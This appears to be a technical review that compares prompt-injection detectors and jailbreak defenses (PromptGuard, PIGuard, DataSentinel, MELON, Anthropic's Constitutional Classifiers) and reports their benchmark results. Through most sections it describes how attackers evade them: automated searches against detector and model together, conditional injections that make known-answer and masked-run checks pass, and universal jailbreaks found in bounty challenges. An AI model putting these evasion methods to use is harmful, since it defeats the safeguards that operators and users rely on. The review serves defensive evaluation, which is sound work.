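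Meta tested PromptGuard 2 on a private benchmark built from datasets it hadn't used in training. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts, the larger model caught 97.5 percent of English attacks, the smaller one 88.7 percent, and version 1 only 21.2 percent. But version 1 did nearly as well as the larger version 2 model on another common measure, the chance that a random attack gets a higher score than a random harmless prompt (98.7 percent versus 99.8 percent). A high score on that measure therefore doesn't show that a detector will catch most attacks at a false positive rate users would tolerate.

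Google Cloud's overview gives no detection or false positive rates for Model Armor. It describes the risk of false positives at each threshold only in terms such as "very low" and "moderate".

Li and Liu compared PIGuard with other detectors on public datasets. They also built NotInject, a test for false positives made up of 339 harmless sentences with words that are common in attacks, such as "ignore". Their table includes version 1 of PromptGuard, the commercial detector Lakera Guard, and GPT-4o, which they asked whether each text was an injection.

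| Detector | Attacks caught | Ordinary text passed | NotInject sentences passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 1 | 97.1% | 26.8% | 0.9% |
| Protect AI | 48.6% | 86.2% | 56.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 53.2% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| GPT-4o | 79.1% | 90.8% | 86.7% |
| PIGuard | 77.4% | 85.7% | 87.3% |

Protect AI's detector caught nearly every attack in the company's own test but missed more than half of these attacks. Zhan and colleagues also used it as the fine-tuned detector in their study, where it caught 61 percent of plain injections. None of the attacks in these three tests targeted the detector, so its detection rate depended heavily on which known attacks the tester chose.

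PromptGuard 1 caught the most attacks, but only because it flagged most text, including 73 percent of ordinary text and all but three of the 339 NotInject sentences.

### Learning from the word "ignore"

Li and Liu traced many false positives to single words. When a programmer asked whether a warning in some code was safe to ignore, Protect AI's detector gave most of its attention to "ignore" and labeled the question an injection. In the training data, that word is far more common in attacks than in ordinary prompts, so the detector could learn to rely on it.

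They used a simple method to remove such shortcuts from PIGuard:

1. They trained a first version and gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token it flagged had become a shortcut.
2. GPT-4o mini wrote 1,000 harmless texts containing one, two or three of those tokens.
3. They added these texts to the training data and trained the detector again from the beginning.

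The share of NotInject sentences that passed rose from 64.3 to 87.3 percent. PIGuard also caught slightly more attacks, 77.4 percent instead of 76.0. A standard technique for removing shortcuts raised the NotInject score almost as much but reduced attack detection to 65.5 percent. Better training data can therefore reduce false positives without weakening detection, at least on known attacks.

The NotInject result probably overstates how well PIGuard performs. Li and Liu didn't train on the test sentences, but the same language model wrote both the training and test sentences using the same prompt, so they are likely to be similar in style. Li and Liu also report that PIGuard beat the best earlier open detector, Protect AI's, by 30.8 percent, but this is a relative improvement. PIGuard averaged 83.5 percent over the three columns and Protect AI's detector averaged 63.8, a difference of about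 20 percentage points.

PromptGuard 2 has far fewer false positives than its predecessor. *Prompt Guard*, a documentation page from Mozilla.ai, reports a false positive rate of 3.2 percent on NotInject as of August 2026. PromptGuard 2 also caught 97.3 percent of the attacks in the Gandalf dataset, but its F1 score on a dataset from the company deepset was only 0.235. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, so at least one of them was below 24 percent. The low score more likely reflects missed attacks, since PromptGuard 2 had few false positives on NotInject.

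### A text that passes both models

To beat a defended system, an attacker needs a text *x* that satisfies two conditions:

$$s(x)<\tau\qquad\text{and}\qquad M(c,x)=a$$

Here *s* is the detector's score, *τ* is its threshold, *M* is the main model, *c* is everything else the model reads, and *a* is the action that the attacker wants. The two conditions conflict only if the wording that makes the model obey also raises the detector's score. The wording of many published attacks does both, because it tells the model to disregard its instructions. But a model will also act on a polite note that looks like part of its task.

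An attacker can search for such a text automatically by targeting both models at once. Carlini and Wagner had already done this with images, and Zhan and colleagues did it with Protect AI's detector, lowering its detection rate from 61 percent to 1 percent on one agent and 10 percent on the other. Nasr and colleagues gave their search attack the detector's verdict and confidence score after each attempt, so the attacking model could revise a text that had almost passed.

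Many of the successful texts looked ordinary and harmless. One that evaded Protect AI's detector described deleting a file as a routine step in the company's procedure for moving meetings. Some companies have procedures like that, so an employee could write the same note legitimately. To tell the two cases apart, a detector would need information about who wrote the note, what the user had asked for and whether the procedure existed. A detector that receives only the note must classify both cases the same way, so any threshold that blocks the attack also blocks the genuine note.

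Under Meta's narrow definition for PromptGuard 2, the harmless note isn't malicious, and neither is any other text that never mentions earlier instructions, even if it is an injection. This should reduce false positives, but it leaves the main model to deal with every injection written as an ordinary request.

### Attack success and lost work

The table shows Nasr and colleagues' results on AgentDojo with Gemini-2.5 Pro as the agent's model. Utility is the benchmark's score for completing users' tasks. The last column counts the queries up to the first successful text, excluding scenarios in which the search failed.

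| Detector | Utility | ASR, ready-made attack | ASR, search attack | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |

Nasr and colleagues write that the search attack's success rate was above 90 percent against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor. Their table gives exactly 90 percent for two of the three, a negligible difference.

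PIGuard resisted the search attack best, and it stopped the ready-made attack completely. But with either PIGuard or Protect AI's detector, the agent completed only about half as many tasks as before. Some of PIGuard's apparent robustness may come from false positives, because a detector that blocks a document for its ordinary contents also blocks any injection in it, however well written. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the detectors would keep even their limited robustness at a threshold with an acceptable false positive rate.

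The attacker was supposed to steal secrets, but Protect AI's detector misclassified some of them as attacks and removed them. This made the affected tasks impossible, so Nasr and colleagues excluded those tasks.

False positives disrupt agents more than chatbots because an agent reads many texts during a single task. If a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless texts, and the errors are independent, an agent that reads 30 texts has a 26 percent chance of losing at least one. Protect AI's own test implies a 9 percent rate, which raises the chance to 94 percent. An agent often can't finish its task without the missing text.

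PromptGuard had almost no effect on ordinary work or on the attacks. It lowered the ready-made attack's success rate only from 30 to 26 percent, and made no difference on Llama-3.3 70B. Meta had reported a much better result from its own test on the same benchmark, AgentDojo. PromptGuard 2 prevented 81.2 percent of attacks and Protect AI's detector prevented 22.2 percent, each with a 3 percent loss of utility. Meta chose each detector's threshold to produce that loss, and it may have used other attacks, so the two results don't necessarily contradict each other. They show that the choice of threshold and attack can matter more than the choice of detector.

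Adding a detector to a model with its own defense gave similar results. Attacks on the 70-billion-parameter Meta SecAlign succeeded 96 percent of the time without a detector, 95 percent with PromptGuard and 64 percent with PIGuard. PIGuard again reduced utility sharply, from 73 to 38 percent.

### Higher attack rates with a detector

In the contest that Nasr and colleagues organized for human attackers, several models seemed easier to attack with a detector in place than without one. The table shows the percentage of submissions that succeeded.

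| Model | No defense, PromptGuard's task | PromptGuard | No defense, Protect AI's task | Protect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 Flash | 9.3% | 23.8% | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| Gemini-2.5 Flash with reasoning | 4.7% | 7.8% | 12.8% | 32.5% |

A detector that only blocks text can hardly make the model behind it more likely to follow injected instructions. As with Spotlighting, the likely explanation is that the rates are calculated per submission, and contestants had a reason to keep resubmitting an attack that worked. They could also have taken text that worked on the undefended version of a challenge and tried it on the defended one.

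The share of submissions that succeed can rise even when a defense makes a model harder to break. Suppose ten people attack an undefended model, and each succeeds on the twentieth try and stops. Ten of their 200 submissions succeed, or 5 percent. One person then attacks the defended model, succeeds on the fortieth try, and submits 40 shorter versions of that attack, half of which work. In total, 21 of these 80 submissions succeed, or 26 percent, although the first success took twice as many tries.

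We can't use the rates to rank the detectors either, because each defense was tested on a different pair of user and attacker tasks. Undefended Gemini-2.5 Flash had attack success rates from 2.7 to 28.8 percent across the contest's five task pairs, a wider range than most of the differences between defended and undefended models. A fairer comparison would randomly assign people to defended and undefended versions of the same tasks.

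### A cheap barrier to unskilled attackers

Detectors are still attractive because they are fast and cheap to run. Li and Liu measured about 15 milliseconds per text for PIGuard and nearly 8 seconds for GPT-4o, which was only slightly more accurate on average. A developer can therefore use a detector to check every text an agent reads, which would be slow and expensive with a large model.

Most attackers also don't run a search with hundreds of queries. Microsoft's catalog page for the first version of Meta's detector, *Prompt Guard 86M*, argues that less motivated attackers usually fall back on common phrases that are easy to detect. An attack has to get past both the detector and the main model's own training. In the tests on Gemini-2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before a first success rose from 13 without a detector to between 21 and 46 with one. If the operator records and investigates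 blocked texts, those extra attempts may expose the attacker.

An attacker can often test injected instructions against a detector in private and send only those that pass. Anyone can download PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector. Model Armor isn't available for download, but Google Cloud's *Model Armor* product page advertises a free tier. The attacker still has to guess how the target's main model will respond.

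Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors have some value against unsophisticated attacks and call them a "useful—but limited" part of a defense. Meta similarly recommends PromptGuard 2 as an additional layer against widely used techniques and warns that attackers may develop ways around it. Meta's *Prompt Guard* guide for developers describes the training data as a collection of known vulnerabilities.

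Meta's paper *LlamaFirewall* (2025) describes a larger protection system that combines PromptGuard 2 with other checks, including one that examines an agent's reasoning for signs that outside text has influenced it. *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a DeepLearning.AI news article, reports that the whole system reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 17.6 to 1.7 percent. That result doesn't separate PromptGuard 2's contribution from that of the other checks.

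Google makes stronger claims about Model Armor in its marketing than in its documentation. On the product page, it promises "comprehensive protections" and says Model Armor blocks sophisticated injections and jailbreaks. In the documentation, Google Cloud advises customers to start with the medium threshold for injections and switch to the high one, which flags only near-certain attacks, if they get too many false positives. For applications such as Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for businesses, it recommends the high threshold from the start.

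## Defenses that rely on a hidden test

Trained classifiers judge a text by its wording, so an injection that reads like an ordinary note can get past them. DataSentinel and MELON, two defenses from 2025, instead give the text to a model and check how the model behaves, using a test that the attacker isn't supposed to see. DataSentinel checks whether the text distracts a model from a simple task. MELON checks whether an agent would take the same action even without the user's request.

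### Repeating a secret key

DataSentinel builds on known-answer detection, which Yohei Nakajima proposed in a 2022 post. The defender draws a random string, called the key, and asks a second model to repeat it while ignoring the text that follows. The suspect text comes next. If it is harmless, the model should repeat the key. If it contains an injected instruction, the model may follow that instead, and the missing key reveals the injection:

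$$D(x)=\begin{cases}\text{contaminated}, & k\notin g(s_d\,\|\,x)\\ \text{clean}, & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *g* is the detector, *s*_d is the instruction to repeat the key *k*, *x* is the suspect text, and ‖ joins two texts.

The method works only if injections easily distract the detector. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, found that a model trained to resist injections makes a very poor detector. With StruQ and SecAlign models in that role, known-answer detection missed 99 and 95 percent of the adapted injections in one test. The team therefore fine-tuned its detector, Mistral-7B, to be more vulnerable to injections than an ordinary model. The training objective was

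$$\min_g\;\frac{1}{|D_t||D_e|}\sum_{D_t,\,D_e}\max_{x_c}\Big[-\ell\big(k,g(s_d\|x_c)\big)-\alpha\,\ell\big(y_e,f(s_t\|x_c)\big)\Big]+\frac{\beta}{|D_t|}\sum_{D_t}\ell\big(k,g(s_d\|x_t)\big)$$

The loss ℓ is small when a model is likely to produce the given output. *D*_t is a set of user tasks, *D*_e is a set of attacker tasks, and *f* is the application's main model. The inner part simulates an attacker searching for a contaminated text *x*_c that makes the detector repeat the key and makes the main model answer the user's instruction *s*_t with the attacker's answer *y*_e. The outer part trains the detector not to repeat the key for such texts, and its last term trains the detector to keep repeating the key for clean texts *x*_t. The weights *α* and *β* were both 1.

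This training is closer to Mądry's adversarial training than SecAlign was, because the attacks change along with the detector. But the simulated attacker was weak. It could change only one short string, shared by all the training examples, and the training alternated between attacker and detector just three times. Liu and colleagues list ten GCG steps per round as their default, but they also report consistently good results above 100 steps, so the ten may be a misprint. The resulting string was gibberish, and the training never included the kind of plain-language trick that a person might think of.

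### The original tests

Liu's team used seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarization, as both user tasks and attacker tasks. Against nine known attacks, DataSentinel missed at most 7 percent of injections for any pair of tasks, and for most pairs it missed none. It wrongly flagged at most 1 percent of clean texts, which came from standard datasets and contained no instructions. The team acknowledges that DataSentinel may also flag harmless instructions, which are common in real emails.

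The team also tested three adaptive attacks, assuming the attacker knew everything except the key. DataSentinel always caught one of them, a handwritten conditional instruction meant to make the detector repeat the key and the main model do the attacker's task. The strongest attack used GCG with random stand-in keys. It evaded DataSentinel at most 6 percent of the time for six of the seven user tasks, but 87 percent of the time when the user's task and the attacker's were both sentiment analysis. In that case, the attacker can change the answer by adding misleading data without any instruction, and DataSentinel detects only instructions.

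GCG ran for only 50 steps, a tenth of the published number. It also had to make the detector output the key and nothing else, although the detection rule accepts any output that contains the key. The team expected this stricter target to make the attack more evasive, but it also made the search harder.

All three adapted attacks used sentiment analysis as the attacker's task. Jia and colleagues, including all five of DataSentinel's inventors, later criticized the tests of StruQ and SecAlign for the same lack of variety.

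### Making the detector repeat the key

Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, argue that the flaw lies in known-answer detection itself. The detector can miss an injection in two ways, so the total probability of a miss is

$$\Pr(\text{miss})=\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$$

Here *ε*₁ is the probability that the detector ignores the injection and repeats the key as asked, and *ε*₂ is the probability that it follows an injection containing an instruction to repeat the key. Ordinary injections don't contain that instruction, so training the detector to follow injections only lowers *ε*₁. If an attacker includes it, the same training raises *ε*₂. The attacker doesn't need to know the key, because the detector can copy it from the prompt.

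Choudhary's team wrote such an attack by hand, without automatic search or access to the model's parameters. Like the conditional instruction that DataSentinel had caught, it made the requested behavior depend on what else was in the prompt. To check that the detector was following the injection, the team also instructed it to add a marker word after the key. In tests with 500 random keys, the detector produced both the key and the marker 94.8 percent of the time.

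The next table shows results for Mistral-7B before fine-tuning and for the fine-tuned version that DataSentinel's developers supplied. Each range covers seven tasks.

| Detector | Clean texts flagged | Standard injections missed | Conditional injections missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Mistral-7B | 79–100% | 0.8–8.5% | 4.5–11.7% |
| DataSentinel | 0–1% | 0% | 46.5–98.7% |

DataSentinel did best when the attacker's task was summarization, the type of task used in its training. For the other six tasks, it missed at least 87 percent of the conditional injections. When the attacker's task was sentiment analysis, it missed 94 percent, compared with none in the original test of a conditional instruction. The new attack was worded differently and left out the genuine data that had surrounded the earlier one, so DataSentinel's success against the earlier version did not extend to conditional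 injections in general.

The injections also worked on the main models. On Claude 4 Sonnet, with sentiment analysis as the attacker's task, the attack success value was 0.94 without the detector and 0.89 with it.

Choudhary and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning did not improve robustness, because the model without fine-tuning missed far fewer conditional injections. But that model flagged at least 79 percent of clean texts, and a detector that flags most texts will miss few injections. Liu's team had measured false positive rates of only 1 to 10 percent for known-answer detection without fine-tuning. This difference is unexplained, but fine-tuning clearly made the detector more usable against ordinary injections.

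Nasr and colleagues got past DataSentinel by using reinforcement learning to find text that made a model detect spam when the user had asked for sentiment analysis, and vice versa. The attack used no conditional instruction. One successful text presented the attacker's task as the main task and the user's task as a step toward it, and the detector still repeated the key.

The main model's accuracy on the attacker's task was over 80 percent in both directions, about the same as without a defense. Random guessing between two labels would give 50 percent. The exception acknowledged in the DataSentinel paper doesn't explain the result, because the user's and attacker's tasks were different.

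### A second run without the user's task

MELON protects agents. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, a different team from the one behind AutoDAN, start from the idea that a successful injection makes an agent's next action depend on the injected text and not on the user's request. If so, the agent should propose the same action when the request is missing. MELON tests this at each step:

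1. The agent reads the results of its earlier tool calls and proposes its next calls as usual.
2. The same model reads those results again, but with a neutral prompt in place of the user's task. The prompt asks for a summary and tells the model to follow any instructions it finds.
3. MELON stores the tool calls from this second run. It keeps them for later steps because the agent may work on the user's task for a while before it acts on the injection.
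4. MELON compares the agent's proposed calls with all the stored ones. If any two are similar enough, it stops the agent before the call takes effect.

MELON compares two calls by turning a short description of each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measuring the cosine between the lists. The threshold was 0.8. For emails, it compares only the recipients, since the message can vary between runs.

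Stopping the agent whenever the second run proposed any tool call would be simpler, but it would also interrupt the many tasks in which the agent had resisted the injection.

Zhu's team tested MELON against four fixed attacks, each on 629 AgentDojo cases. The attack success rates below are averages over the four attacks, and utility is the share of user tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Model | ASR, no defense | ASR, MELON | Utility, no defense | Utility, MELON |
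|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.1% | 0.2% | 80.4% | 68.0% |
| o3-mini | 15.8% | 1.0% | 57.7% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 28.5% | 1.3% | 74.9% | 63.9% |

MELON also roughly doubles the number of model calls. With GPT-4o, it raised a false alarm on 9 of 97 harmless user tasks. The team argues that these alarms identified real risks, because each user had asked the agent to follow unchecked instructions from an outside source. One user had asked the agent to pay a bill using the payment details in the bill itself. People will want assistants to do such tasks, so the alarms still make MELON less useful.

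The team examined 66 attacks that MELON had missed and found that 73 percent achieved their goal through the agent's reply instead of a tool call. MELON can't detect such attacks because it compares only tool calls. It would miss, for example, an injection that gets an assistant to recommend a particular kettle.

### What "provable" means

The word "provable" in MELON's title refers to a mathematical bound for an extended version with *n* different neutral prompts. The extended version averages the similarity scores from the *n* masked runs and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold *θ*. Zhu and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent random quantities, to bound the probability of missing an attack:

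$$\Pr(\text{miss})\le \exp\!\big(-2n(\mu_V-\theta)^2\big)$$

Here *μ*_V is the expected similarity score under attack. A matching bound for false alarms uses *μ*_B, the expected score without an attack. Both bounds shrink quickly as *n* grows, provided that *μ*_B < *θ* < *μ*_V.

In the team's example, the two expected scores are 0.3 and 0.7, the threshold is 0.5, and there are 100 neutral prompts. The formula gives a bound of about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴, not the printed 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. The main experiments used only one neutral prompt, which with the same scores gives a bound of 92 percent, too high to be a useful guarantee.

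The larger problem is that the proof assumes attacks score above the threshold *θ* on average. An attacker, who chooses the text, can try to make the two runs differ, which lowers the average score *μ*_V. If *μ*_V falls below *θ*, the bound no longer applies, and adding more neutral prompts makes a miss more likely. The scores also need to be independent, but all the masked runs use the same model and read the same injected text. The proof therefore shows how averaging reduces random errors but doesn't rule out systematic errors caused by an attacker.

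### Different behavior in the two runs

Nasr and colleagues ran their search attack against MELON on Llama-3.3 70B. The attack succeeded in 76 percent of cases, even with no information about the defense. By chance, it had found texts that triggered the attacker's tool calls in the normal run but not in the run where the user's task was masked, so MELON had no matching calls to detect.

When the attacking model had full knowledge of MELON's design and code, it quickly learned to make the ordinary and masked runs differ on purpose. It wrote conditional instructions to carry out the attacker's actions in the ordinary run and produce only a harmless summary in the masked run, which raised the success rate to 95 percent. Without a defense, the same search always succeeded on this model, so MELON stopped about a quarter of attacks when the attacker didn't know about it and 5 percent when the attacker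 did.

MELON did better in the contest for human attackers. On one model, 0.4 percent of submissions succeeded with MELON, compared with 11.1 percent without a defense. Although these rates are per submission rather than per person, MELON seemed to make the task harder for contestants who had no reason to suspect it was in use. Contestants still produced 69 successful injections against it.

### Secret tests and secret keys

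Liu's team justified hiding DataSentinel's key by pointing out that cryptography also assumes attackers don't know the secret key. The comparison is fair in some ways, because DataSentinel's key is the kind of small, replaceable secret that Kerckhoffs's principle allows. It is a string of seven capital letters, and there are about 8 billion of those, so an attacker can't realistically guess the right one. The defender can also draw a new one for every text.

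A bank can use a secret key to compute a code for each payment order, and a forger without the key can't compute a valid code for a new order. In DataSentinel, by contrast, the attacker only has to get the detector to repeat the key, which the detector has in front of it while it reads the attacker's text. A longer or more random key would not help. Choudhary and colleagues compare this to weaknesses in early encryption schemes that looked secure to anyone who studied only the encrypted messages. In a chosen-ciphertext attack, for example, an attacker who doesn't have the key submits messages and learns from how the key's owner decrypts them.

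MELON's neutral prompt is even less like a secret key, since its wording is fixed and published. A defender could write a private one or choose at random among several. Zhu's team tried five, and the attack success rate stayed between 0.95 and 1.43 percent, so changing the prompt would probably not weaken the defense much. But an attacker may not need to know the wording. Choudhary's team argues that in known-answer detection, the test and the user's real task are different requests, so injected text can ask for different behavior in each. The same reasoning seems to apply to MELON, and the 76 percent success rate of attackers with no knowledge of the defense supports it.

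Defenders also can't count on models to keep private wording secret. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with their default safety settings, and an adaptive attacker extracted every embedded secret from all three. It needed no more than ten rounds for Gemini and GPT-5.4. The attacker could see the models' responses, which someone who only plants text in a web page often can't.

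Training the detector on conditional injections might stop the known ones, but Choudhary and colleagues expect attackers to keep finding new wordings. They recommend no longer requiring the detector to follow injected instructions, and instead examining which parts of the text influence its answer. A detector called Attention Tracker already looks for shifts in a model's attention from the user's instruction to an injected one, but Jia and colleagues found it largely ineffective against adaptive attacks.

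## Layered output classifiers and agents restricted by design

DataSentinel and MELON failed because the attacker's text could influence the test meant to catch it. Two other defenses from early 2025, which Nasr and colleagues did not test, make narrower claims. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen requests and replies for help with a few kinds of weapon, and Anthropic paid people to try to get past them. CaMeL protects agents by writing the plan before any outside text arrives.

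### From written rules to classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) use one classifier to check requests to Anthropic's model Claude and another to check its replies. They target only information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and mainly want to prevent universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get detailed answers to most questions in that field. They argue that someone without expertise would need help with many steps of a weapons project and couldn't tell correct answers from wrong ones, so an occasional successful jailbreak would not be enough.

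The "constitution" is a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, written in ordinary language. For example, it permits recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Sharma's team turned the list into training data in four steps:

1. A model without safety training wrote requests in every category, with harmful and harmless replies.
2. The team translated and paraphrased these texts and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks.
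3. A model that had descriptions of known jailbreaks wrote new attacks.
4. The team added harmless requests from contractors to reduce false positives.

If a new danger appears, the team can edit the rules and generate new data. Both classifiers are fine-tuned versions of Claude, so they are much larger than the injection detectors.

The output classifier has to work while Claude is still writing, because users see the reply as it appears. After each token, it estimates whether the complete reply will be harmful, and the service stops the reply if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Training minimizes

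$$\mathcal L=\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T})+\sum_{T'=1}^{T}\mathcal L_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\;p(y=1\mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

Here *t*₁:_T is a reply of *T* tokens, and *y* is 1 if the whole reply is harmful and 0 otherwise. The sum penalizes a wrong estimate *p* after every token. The first term, weighted by *λ*, is the usual next-token prediction loss, which keeps the classifier close to an ordinary language model.

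### Two months of paid attacks

Anthropic first tested a prototype through HackerOne, which runs bug bounties. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part. They knew how the system was built and were offered up to $15,000 to get answers to ten forbidden questions with one jailbreak. Most could revise a submission once after learning which of their answers had passed. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours over two months, with a 90 percent interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic paid out $95,000.

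None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gave, though nine answered more than six at that level. No report answered more than five questions in detail similar to the unprotected model's, and the most successful participant reached that higher level on six questions across all their reports.

Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, was disappointed that only a universal jailbreak counted, because a partial one would also reveal worrying gaps. The results support his point. Four reports contained an adequate answer, at the half-detail level, to even the hardest question, so the participants together had answered all ten. An attacker who collected several people's jailbreaks could have done the same.

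Sharma's team replies in part that many of the best reports had exploited the grading, either by rewording a question until it was almost harmless or by getting very long responses that covered enough of the expected points. These responses probably scored higher than their usefulness justified. The team also estimated the effect on projects with many steps, assuming that an attacker gets a detailed answer to each step 60 percent of the time. An attacker who needed detailed answers to all ten steps of a project would then succeed only 0.6 percent of the time. But this assumes that every step is equally hard and that failures are independent, and an attacker may find some of the missing answers elsewhere.

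One report did seem to succeed on all ten questions. It benefited from a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier flagged a reply. Sharma and colleagues don't count this as a failure of the classifiers, but the error would have helped a real attacker just as much.

The prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so its resistance to attack is poor evidence of how well a usable version would resist.

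### A usable version and a public challenge

For the next version, Sharma's team trained smaller classifiers, described many more kinds of harmless content in the rules, and covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the announcement published with the paper, reports a test of 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, which succeeded 86 percent of the time against Claude alone and 4.4 percent with the classifiers. Some prompts used tricks absent from the training data, but nobody revised any prompts in response to the classifiers, so the test was closer to static than adaptive.

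The classifiers added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The rise was larger than average for questions about chemistry. A version with rules for all four kinds of weapon wrongly refused about 1.74 percent of traffic.

From February 3 to 10, 2025, anyone could attack a protected version of Claude online in a challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants who passed at least one question, with more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work between them. All 13,960 users together spent more than 10,000 hours. Two days after the start, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

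The system held for five days, but four participants, one of them a team of two, passed all eight questions in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and it paid the winners $55,000 in total. Most of the successful methods were familiar, such as disguised wording and role play.

Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether a reply was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also didn't update the classifiers during the week or block people who repeatedly triggered them, although it could with real customers.

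The total of 3,700 hours overstates the time a successful attack takes, because people who failed spent most of those hours. Anthropic's later tests of a system with the same design give a better estimate for a skilled attacker. Red teamers found four universal jailbreaks in these tests, and they reported spending an average of 27 hours to find one.

### Reading the request and the reply together

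*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports those tests and shows that the first generation had a basic weakness because one classifier saw only the request and the other only the reply. An attacker could scatter a harmful request through harmless-looking text, or have the model disguise its reply so that it made sense only alongside the request.

Such disguises also make the model less capable. Without one, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2 percent on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science exam. With one disguise it scored 32.3 percent, and with another it scored 49 percent. A jailbreak may therefore get past the classifiers and still produce a poor answer. But the gap between the two scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's capability less.

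The new "exchange classifier" evaluates the reply together with the request. This took a lot of compute, so Cunningham's team added a lighter first stage that checks all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier. Because the first stage doesn't block anything, it can raise many false alarms without annoying users.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula that turns Claude's internal states into a score. Claude has to compute those states anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. JBShield had also read a model's internal states, but Cunningham's probe is trained to give a score throughout the reply. That creates a difficulty in training. Suppose two replies begin with the same harmless sentence and only one of them later becomes harmful. An ordinary loss would push the score for that shared sentence toward 50 percent. Cunningham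 and colleagues therefore used

$$\mathcal L=\sum_t w_t\,\mathcal L_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big),\qquad w_t=\frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}$$

where *z̄*_t is the probe's raw score at token *t*, averaged over the last 16 tokens, *σ* converts it to a probability, and *τ* is a constant. Tokens with low scores get almost no weight, so the probe can give the harmless sentence a low score without a penalty. If a harmless reply gets a high score anywhere, that token gets a large weight and a large penalty.

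When the probe's score is high enough, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 also checks the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The combination did better than either alone because the two tended to make different mistakes.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, also describes a model's internal states as much harder to manipulate than its final output. The attack on JBShield had manipulated internal states, but it used the model's gradients, which Anthropic's customers don't have.

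Cunningham's team had people attack each design with eight target questions. The team counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused | Added compute, first generation = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
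| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, but the counts are too small to show that it is more robust. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If attempts are independent, the chance of finding one or none at that rate is about 12 percent. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the team changed the questions and the payments partway through.

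The savings in compute are much clearer than the improvement in refusals, which depends on the baseline. The final system adds only about 1 percent to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell 87 percent, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent. But the 0.38 percent comes from the small 2025 sample, and when Cunningham's team measured the first-generation design again, its refusal rate was 0.073 percent. From that baseline, the drop is about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones.

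The paid red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. They had also found none in the two-stage system without the probe, but according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the bounty program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The failure of a large group of paid attackers therefore did not rule out a universal jailbreak in that system, and it may not rule one out in the final system either.

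### Tests by governments and other outsiders

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that red teamers from the American and British government institutes for AI testing had already found several weaknesses in earlier versions of the company's safeguards, including a universal jailbreak that got past the usual detection. Anthropic responded by changing their design instead of just blocking that attack.

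In February 2026, UK AISI published an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks for both Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier protecting OpenAI's GPT-5. The jailbreaks also worked on harmful questions that the attack hadn't used to find them. It is unclear whether the attack would succeed against the final system with the probe.

The effort required for a jailbreak has changed despite these breaks. UK AISI also compared two models released six months apart, and experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one as the other for certain kinds of harmful request. The institute has still found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, and protection varies widely between models.

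*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports on a less demanding attack, in which the research organization FAR.AI ran a sample of common jailbreaks and combinations of them against several companies' main models in July 2026. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not fail. FAR.AI calls its test a minimum standard and warns that passing it doesn't guarantee security. The test covers each model's safeguards as a whole, so it can't show how much of the protection came from classifiers.

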